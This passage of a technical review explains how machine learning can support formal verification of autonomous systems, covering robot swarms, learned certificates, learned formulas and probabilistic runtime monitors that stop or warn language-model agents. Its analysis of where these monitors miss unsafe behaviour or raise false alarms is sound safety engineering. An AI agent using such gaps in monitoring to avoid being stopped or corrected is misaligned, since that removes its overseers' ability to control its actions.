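Only two of the 46 studies concerned systems in which several agents learn together, although these are a likely source of emergent behaviour. The review excluded work on autonomous systems in general, so it may understate the research on interactions. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues argue in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that researchers mostly verify individual models and should also verify how components interact. They acknowledge that this could require a lot of resources because each component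 may need a different method.

### Results from an unfinished search

An engine that cannot finish a proof can still find faults, as one did in the pitch study. Engineers can check each counterexample even if the model is imperfect or the search is incomplete.

The engine may also be able to prove a property for part of the input region. Irfan and colleagues did this when they tested how their networks responded to small input changes. If a region failed the check, they divided it into smaller regions and checked each one, down to a minimum size. They could then report how much of the original region had passed.

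Engineers could divide the pitch study's stable zone in the same way. Suppose they split it into 1,000 cells of starting states, and the engine proves that the property holds for 900, finds violations in 20 and runs out of time on 80. They could then claim that no run of the model starting in those 900 cells violates the property within the period checked. Because the aircraft may start in some cells far more often than in others, these results would not justify calling it 90% safe.

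The 80 undecided cells are also not a random sample. Many may lie close to the boundary between starting states from which the aircraft settles and those from which it does not, where even a small approximation can prevent a proof. These cells are therefore worth dividing again or testing with more simulations. If those simulations find no violation, the cells remain undecided.

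## Other ways to divide the work between learning and formal verification

In Raman and Jeppu's design, a trained classifier defines what counts as harm, so a system can pass formal verification and still cause harm that the classifier misses. Engineers can avoid this problem by not using a learned model, or by giving the model a task where its mistakes do less damage.

### Formal verification of swarms without learning

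A robot swarm is hard to verify formally because its size can change. Robots may break down, or an operator may add more, and a proof for one number of robots may not hold for another. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) gives the example of a simple rule that keeps ten flying robots in formation but fails when an eleventh joins.

They call a property φ emergent if it holds in every swarm above a certain size:

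S(n) ⊨ φ for every n ≥ t

Here S(n) is the swarm with n robots and t is the emergence threshold. This definition does not involve harm, and the designers will often want the property.

Engineers describe a single robot: its possible states, the actions its rules permit in each state, and how its state changes in response to its neighbours and the environment. They also write the property in a temporal logic that can express what a robot knows. The method then has four steps:

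1. Build an abstract model that follows a few robots individually. For all the others, the model records only which states at least one robot occupies, so it can represent a swarm of any size.
2. List the paths through this model, cutting off any path that repeats a cycle more often than the property can distinguish.
3. Count how many robots are enough to produce every behaviour on these paths. This number is t.
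4. Check the property in a swarm of exactly t robots with an ordinary model checker.

Adding robots beyond t produces no behaviour that affects the property, so the property either holds for t robots and every larger swarm, or fails for all of them. Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that the method is sound and complete.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied it to a simplified version of the Beta algorithm, which is meant to gather robots into a group. The robots moved on a 5 × 5 grid and could communicate only with robots in the same or adjacent cells. The property to be checked was that every robot knows it will eventually be permanently connected to all the others. The threshold was 16, and they state that a model checker would find the property false at that size. A swarm of 16 or more robots is therefore not certain to gather permanently.

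This result may depend heavily on the value of one parameter, β. In the algorithm, a robot turns back if it loses contact with another robot and fewer than β of its neighbours can still detect the lost one. Kouvaros and Lomuscio set β to 0, and since a count can't be less than zero, no robot in their example ever turns back.

The last step can also be demanding. Sixteen robots on 25 cells have up to 25¹⁶ (about 2 × 10²²) arrangements. Treating the robots as interchangeable reduces this to about 63 billion, but the model must record more than their positions. Kouvaros and Lomuscio left the software implementation to future work.

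Their method can cover swarms of any size, which no set of training runs can do. But it can prove only properties that somebody has written down, so it would detect a swarm that hovers in place only if someone had specified that the swarm must reach its destination.

### Classifiers that select cases

Teams often have more recorded runs than an engine can examine, so they can use a classifier to choose suspicious runs for the engine to check against a written property. For each flagged run, the engine can search all the runs that start from nearly the same state or meet slightly different disturbances. The classifier affects only where the engine searches, because the written property determines what counts as harm.

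SAFER's anomaly detector flagged about 16% of normal entries and missed about 18% of corrupted ones. Suppose a classifier has the same error rates on 100,000 runs, of which 1,000 are negative.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative runs | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable runs | 15,840 | 83,160 | 99,000 |
| Total | 16,660 | 83,340 | 100,000 |

About 95% of the flags are false alarms, whereas about 84% of the flags in the SAFER experiments were correct. The only reason for the difference is that half of the SAFER entries were corrupted, while negative runs are rare.

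The selection is still useful. If the engine needs one minute per run, the work falls from 69 days to less than 12. The classifier also finds almost five times as many negative runs as a random choice of 16,660 runs, which would include about 167.

False alarms only add checking time, because the engine examines each flagged run and finds no violation in the acceptable ones. They would block a proof if the classifier were the property being verified, but here they do not, so a team can use a more cautious threshold. If such a threshold caught 99% of the negative runs but flagged half of the acceptable ones, the engine would have to examine 50,490 runs. This would take 35 days, but the classifier would miss only 10 negative runs instead of 180.

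The misses are a more serious problem, because the engine never examines those runs. Proving that every flagged run was harmless would not show that the other 83,340 were. A sensible precaution is to have the engine also examine some unflagged runs chosen at random. Examining 1,000 of them would take about 17 hours and have about an 89% chance of including at least one of the 180 misses, which would show the team that the classifier was overlooking something.

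These figures illustrate the method but are not evidence that it works. Dreossi and colleagues did use a related idea to narrow their search when they tested the braking car. Selecting cases also requires a written property, so it would not help with passenger comfort unless someone could write a formula for comfort.

### Classifiers that imitate a model checker

A model checker may be too slow to use on board a moving vehicle. In *How to Learn a Model Checker*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) instead trained neural networks to predict whether a system starting from a given state can reach an unsafe state within a fixed time. People had already specified the unsafe states, so the networks had to learn only which starting states lead to them.

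Despite the paper's title, the training labels came from simulation. The systems were deterministic, so each starting state fully determined what followed, and one simulation was enough to label it. A simulation could still miss an unsafe state that the system entered and left between two time steps.

Phan and colleagues tested the method on a model of a spiking neuron, an inverted pendulum and a quadcopter controller with seven variables. The best classifiers were 99.82% to 100% accurate and took about a millisecond per answer. Their false-negative rates ranged from 0 to 0.0007.

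These rates are not comparable with SAFER's 18%, because they are shares of all test states, including safe ones. A rate of 0.0007 means seven misses in 10,000 test states. If 500 of those states were dangerous, the classifier would have missed 1.4% of the dangerous ones. By the 3/n rule, even a classifier with no misses among 20,000 test states could still miss up to 1.5 per 10,000.

*Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (Phan, Paoletti and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to six benchmarks. A hybrid system, such as a heater that switches on and off, combines continuous change with sudden changes of mode. For some labels, the researchers used dReal, a solver that can prove that no unsafe state is reachable from a given state. If it failed to prove this, they asked it to prove that an unsafe state is reachable. They planned to label the state as dangerous if both proofs failed,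 but one always succeeded.

The best classifiers for the six benchmarks were 99.25% to 99.98% accurate, with false-negative rates from 0 to 0.0033. Phan and colleagues then searched specifically for misses:

1. Search for states that the classifier calls safe but from which the system can reach an unsafe state.
2. Add these states to the training data with the correct label.
3. Retrain the classifier and search again.

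Such tuning, together with adjustments to the threshold, reduced the highest false-negative rate from 0.0033 to 0.0015. The researchers also produced plenty of dangerous states for training by starting from an unsafe state and running the model backwards.

Both techniques depend on a written definition of an unsafe state. A solver or simulator can use that definition to label any state, so a computer can recognise a miss without human help. In the pitch study, someone would have to judge the comfort of every run the search proposed.

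More recent research has added statistical guarantees for individual predictions. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes work that combines runtime verification with conformal prediction to forecast a system's future states, citing a 2023 paper by Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti. Paoletti also worked on both of the earlier studies.

A classifier of this kind is a good choice when a fast answer is worth a small risk of error. It cannot replace the model checker in a proof, because it may be wrong about a state that nobody tested.

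### Learned certificates

Learning can contribute to a proof without weakening it if an exact method checks the result. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but confirming that 83 × 97 is correct is quick. A certificate is this kind of answer for a verification problem. It is a function that proves the property if the function meets certain conditions.

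A barrier certificate, for example, uses a function B to define an inductive invariant, a set of states that the system can never leave. B must be zero or less in every starting state and greater than zero in every harmful state, and no step of the system may raise B from zero or less to above zero.

In the earlier example, a controller halves an aircraft's deviation at each step, x(k + 1) = 0.5·x(k), from a starting deviation between −1 and 1. If a deviation of 3 or more in either direction is harmful, a learner might first propose B(x) = x − 2. The solver rejects this and returns the counterexample x = −3, a harmful state where B is −5. The learner then proposes B(x) = x² − 4. This is at most −3 in the starting states and at least 5 in the harmful ones, and it never rises, because halving x makes x² smaller or leaves it at zero. The certificate proves that the aircraft stays safe for any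 number of steps, whereas the simple interval calculation could not show this even for ten steps.

Engineers call this exchange counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that it works on many different problems, even though the learner is imprecise. The tool FOSSIL uses the method to find certificates for physical systems and can also design controllers for them.

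Barrier certificates prove that something bad never happens. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) uses a different certificate, a ranking function, to prove that something good keeps happening. One example is a hardware controller that fills a buffer with seven packets, empties it and starts again. The property to prove is that the buffer becomes full and becomes empty again and again, forever.

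The procedure for the "full" half of the property is:

1. A program builds a small automaton that recognises violations. At any moment it can move to a marked state, and it can remain there only while the buffer is not full. A run that violates the property would let it stay in the marked state forever.
2. A simulator runs the controller and the automaton together from random states and records pairs of consecutive states.
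3. A learning algorithm trains a neural network V that assigns a number to each state. The number must never rise, and it must fall at every step that begins in the marked state.
4. A program converts the network to whole-number arithmetic, so that a solver can analyse it exactly.
5. The solver searches for any possible step that breaks the rule for V. If it finds one, the procedure adds that step to the training data and returns to the third step of this list.
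6. If no such step exists, the property holds.

For each recorded pair of states, the training tries to reduce this penalty to zero:

max(0, V(next) − V(now) + ε·m)

Here m is 1 if the step begins in the marked state and 0 otherwise, and ε is the smallest acceptable fall.

In the buffer example, V is one more than the number of steps until the buffer is next full. It is 8 when the buffer is empty, falls by one as each packet arrives, and reaches 1 when the buffer is full. If the buffer never filled, V would have to fall forever. This is impossible because the hardware has a finite number of states, so V has a lowest value.

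The solver checks only one step, but it does so from every possible state. The proof therefore covers runs of any length, unlike the 200-frame check in the pitch study. The proof is also valid even though the network learned from a limited sample of runs, because a badly trained network fails the solver's check and leaves the engineers with no proof rather than a false one.

Giacobbe and colleagues tested their prototype on 194 verification tasks from ten hardware designs, with a limit of five hours per task.

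| Tool | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Neural model checking | 180 |
| Best commercial tool | 156 |
| nuXmv | 117 |
| ABC | 57 |

The network had hidden layers of only 8 and 5 neurons. Training usually took less than five minutes, and checking took longer than training in 97% of the tasks. Only four tasks needed retraining after the solver found a counterexample, because the random runs already covered most of the unusual cases.

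Neural model checking did worse than other tools on some designs. It completed none of the ten tasks for a video display controller because training got stuck before the penalty reached zero, while the commercial tool completed all ten. Such a failure does not show that the design is faulty. For another design, the other tools finished in under a second, while neural model checking took a few minutes. Giacobbe and colleagues acknowledge that results on these common hardware patterns may not carry over to other problems.

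The results are still strong evidence that learning can speed up formal verification without making it less sound. But hardware is a favourable case, because a digital circuit usually matches its design much more closely than an aircraft matches a set of simplified equations.

A learned model can also propose a simpler version of the system instead of a certificate. *NeuroAbs* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model rewrites parts of a circuit design and the solver Z3 checks that each rewritten part still allows every behaviour of the original. So if the simplified circuit has no violation, neither does the original. A mistake by the language model can waste time or lead to a spurious counterexample, but it cannot produce a false proof as long as the solver is correct.

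All of these methods therefore depend on the solver. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes the same dependence in a system that combines neural network solvers with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. The theorem prover has to accept the solvers' results without checking them. The paper suggests having the solvers produce proofs that the theorem prover can check, which would remove much of this dependence.

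A certificate also needs a written property. Engineers could use a certificate to prove that a model never produces behaviour that a classifier flags, which might make such proofs faster. But to conclude that the model has no negative emergent behaviour, they would still have to assume that the classifier flags all the negative emergent behaviour the model can produce.

### Learned formulas

Engineers who cannot write a property themselves can have a program learn one from labelled runs in a form that people can read. A common approach is to start with a template and let the program choose the numbers. For the pitch study, a template might be

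□(timer > T → |e| < a)

This means that once *T* frames have passed since the set point changed, the error *e* must stay below *a* degrees in either direction.

Suppose T is 200 frames and there are six labelled runs. The largest error after frame 200 is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 degrees in the three comfortable runs, and 1.1, 1.8 and 3.0 degrees in the three uncomfortable ones. Any limit above 0.5 and up to 1.1 degrees separates the two groups, and the program might choose the midpoint, 0.8.

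An engineer can then read the formula and question it. There were no examples between 0.5 and 1.1 degrees, so the engineer might prefer a stricter limit of 0.6. The engineer might also notice that the formula does not limit the pitch rate, so it would permit a rapid vibration of half a degree, and add a condition on the pitch rate. This omission would be much harder to spot in a neural network.

A verification engine can also use the formula as an ordinary property, without analysing a second neural network at every frame. A runtime monitor can check it with very little computation.

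Wang and Wei show how such a monitor works for rules with a deadline. One of their traffic rules requires a car to stop within 100 time units if it sees a yellow light and a stop line:

□((yellow light ∧ stop line) → ◇[0,100] stopped)

The symbol ◇[0,100] means "at some moment in the next 100 time units". The monitor starts a countdown from 100 when the light and the line are both ahead. It resets if the car stops in time and reports a violation if the countdown runs out first. Wang and Wei took this rule from earlier work that formalised traffic laws, but the same monitor would work for a learned formula of this form.

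A readable formula can still be wrong, because the program learns it from the same labels a classifier would use and can overlook the same unfamiliar kinds of harm. The formula is also limited by its template. If the template covers only one aircraft's error, the formula cannot describe two drones on a collision course, however many examples the program receives. A much richer template could avoid this, but the formula may then become too long for anyone to understand.

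Some methods learn a diagram instead of a formula. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds finite-state machines from recordings of AI agents at work, using only positive examples. In each machine, an arrow joins two steps if one directly followed the other in at least one recorded run. A machine takes milliseconds to build. The paper uses the machines to predict an agent's next step, predict failures and stop unpromising runs early.

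People can inspect such a diagram, but it can hide interactions. Suppose the recorded runs include A → B → C and D → B → E. The diagram then also permits A → B → E, although no run contained it. If B is harmless after D but E is dangerous whenever A came first, each arrow looks normal and only the combination is harmful, as can easily happen with emergent harm.

### Learned probabilistic models of agents

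Formal verification is especially difficult for agents that rely on language models, because nobody can specify exactly what such an agent will do next, and it may act differently when given the same task twice. *AgentGuard* (2025) therefore argues that engineers should estimate the probability of failure instead of asking whether failure is possible. The proposed system monitors an agent, learns a probabilistic model of its "emergent behavior" and passes that model to a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the probability of particular outcomes.

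Wang and Wei developed a similar system, ProbGuard, and tested it in more detail. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The system works as follows:

1. Experts define the unsafe states and choose a few yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen.
2. A program converts each moment of a recorded run into a list of answers. Each possible list is one state of the model.
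3. The program counts how often each state follows each other state and turns the counts into probabilities. In the example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 steps from the state in which it stood in the kitchen with the stove off, a probability of 16.85%.
4. The model checker PRISM calculates the probability of staying safe from each state.
5. While the robot works, a monitor looks up this probability for the current state. If it is below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the robot or adds a warning to its instructions.

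The result of the second and third steps is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. To see how the calculation works, suppose the stove is on and the robot is out of the kitchen. At each step it has a 70% chance of returning and turning off the stove, a 20% chance of staying away, and a 10% chance of exceeding the time limit. If p is the probability of staying safe, then

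p = 0.7 + 0.2p, so p = 0.875

With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would intervene.

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on the language model GPT-4o mini. A higher threshold makes the monitor more cautious.

| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
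| Warns the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes but also most of the useful work. About 87% of tasks ended with neither an unsafe outcome nor a completed task. Warnings were a much better compromise because the agent could often change its plan and continue.

The ProbGuard paper also tests its monitor on a simulated self-driving car, whose software does not use a language model, and reports warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a violation. This figure is misleading on its own because, at the threshold that produced it (0.7), the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe test run. At a threshold of 0.5, the false alarm rate was 75%.

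At 0.3 there were no false alarms, and the monitor still warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. But the warning time varied from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, and was less than a second in three scenarios. Each check takes about 0.1 seconds, so a warning of 0.01 seconds would be useless.

These tests used only 30 recorded runs per scenario. Wang and Wei calculate that the driving models would need between 185 and 1,016 runs to estimate the probability of a violation to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for a stronger guarantee that covers a wider range of properties. The results are evidence that the monitor can be useful, but the models that produced them used too few runs for these guarantees to apply.

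Small samples are likely to miss rare harm. If an event occurs in one run in 100, there is a 74% chance that 30 runs will not include it. To allow for this, the household models add one to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible. If a state has three possible successors and the robot has left it 30 times without reaching one of them, that successor gets a probability of 1/33, or 3%. In the driving tests, a guarantee would have required far too many runs with this adjustment, so the researchers used the unadjusted frequencies. A transition that never appears in the recordings then has a probability of zero, and the monitor cannot warn of harm that depends on it.

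More data would not correct a poor choice of states. If the model does not record whether the robot has already received a reminder about the stove, it gives the same probability to a robot that is on its way back and one that has forgotten. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their guarantee covers errors from limited sampling but not errors from a poor choice of states.

Two papers address this weakness. *TriCEGAR* (2026) notes that developers who use systems like AgentGuard have to define the states by hand, and proposes a method that constructs them automatically from execution logs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests whether a Markov chain fits an agent's runs by comparing a model that uses only the present state with one that also uses the previous state. For example, if an agent retries a failed search once but gives up after a second failure, its next action depends on more than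 the latest failure, so the simpler model is wrong. The method also compares the agent's predicted and observed times to success.

The researchers tried this on seven controlled test frameworks, using half of the runs to build each model and half to test it. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps never differed from the observed one by more than 0.053, and the tests rejected none of the models. This is encouraging, but it does not prove the models correct. The researchers have not yet applied the method to raw runs from the widely used agent benchmarks SWE-bench and τ-bench.

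Other methods do not need to learn how the agent behaves. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that engineers define in advance, in which the language model may take any available action. A proof about such a model holds whichever of those actions the language model takes, but it is harder to obtain because the engine has to check actions that the agent would almost never take.

In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) combine written security policies with detectors that sometimes fail, such as a program that looks for personal information. They calculate an upper limit on the probability that the agent violates the policy, one that holds whether or not the detectors tend to fail together. Suppose that data can leak only if two detectors both miss it, and that they miss 2% and 5% of leaks. If their failures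 are independent, both miss 0.1% of leaks. In the worst case, the second misses every leak that the first misses, so both miss 2%, which is the sound limit.

This represents an imperfect classifier more accurately than treating its output as certain, because the result includes the error rate. The limit is correct only if the estimated error rates are correct, and distribution shift can make those estimates too low.

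None of these probabilistic methods would automatically reveal harm that arises between agents. A chain learned from household robots working alone contains no state in which two robots get in each other's way. Engineers would have to record the agents together and choose states that describe the whole group, which again requires some idea of what might go wrong.

### What each arrangement must trust

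The table compares these arrangements with the 2019 design. All that use an engine or a solver also rely on it being free of errors.

| Arrangement | What engineers must trust | Effect of a learning error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier as the property (2019 design) | The system model, and the classifier to miss no reachable harm | A miss can leave harm in a system that has passed the check. A false alarm can prevent a proof. |
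| Formal verification alone | The system model and the written property | None, because nothing is learned |
| Classifier selects cases | The system model, the written property, and the classifier for any claim about unexamined runs | A miss goes unexamined. A false alarm wastes time. |
| Classifier imitates a model checker | The definition of unsafe states, the source of the labels, and the test states as a fair sample of those in service | The classifier gives a wrong answer about some states. |
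| Learned certificate | The system model and the written property | The proof fails or takes longer. |
| Learned formula | The labels, the template and the people who review the formula | The formula permits harm or forbids acceptable behaviour, but a reader may notice. |
| Learned probabilistic model | The definition of unsafe states, the choice of states in the model, and the recorded runs as a fair sample | The estimated probability of harm is too high or too low. |
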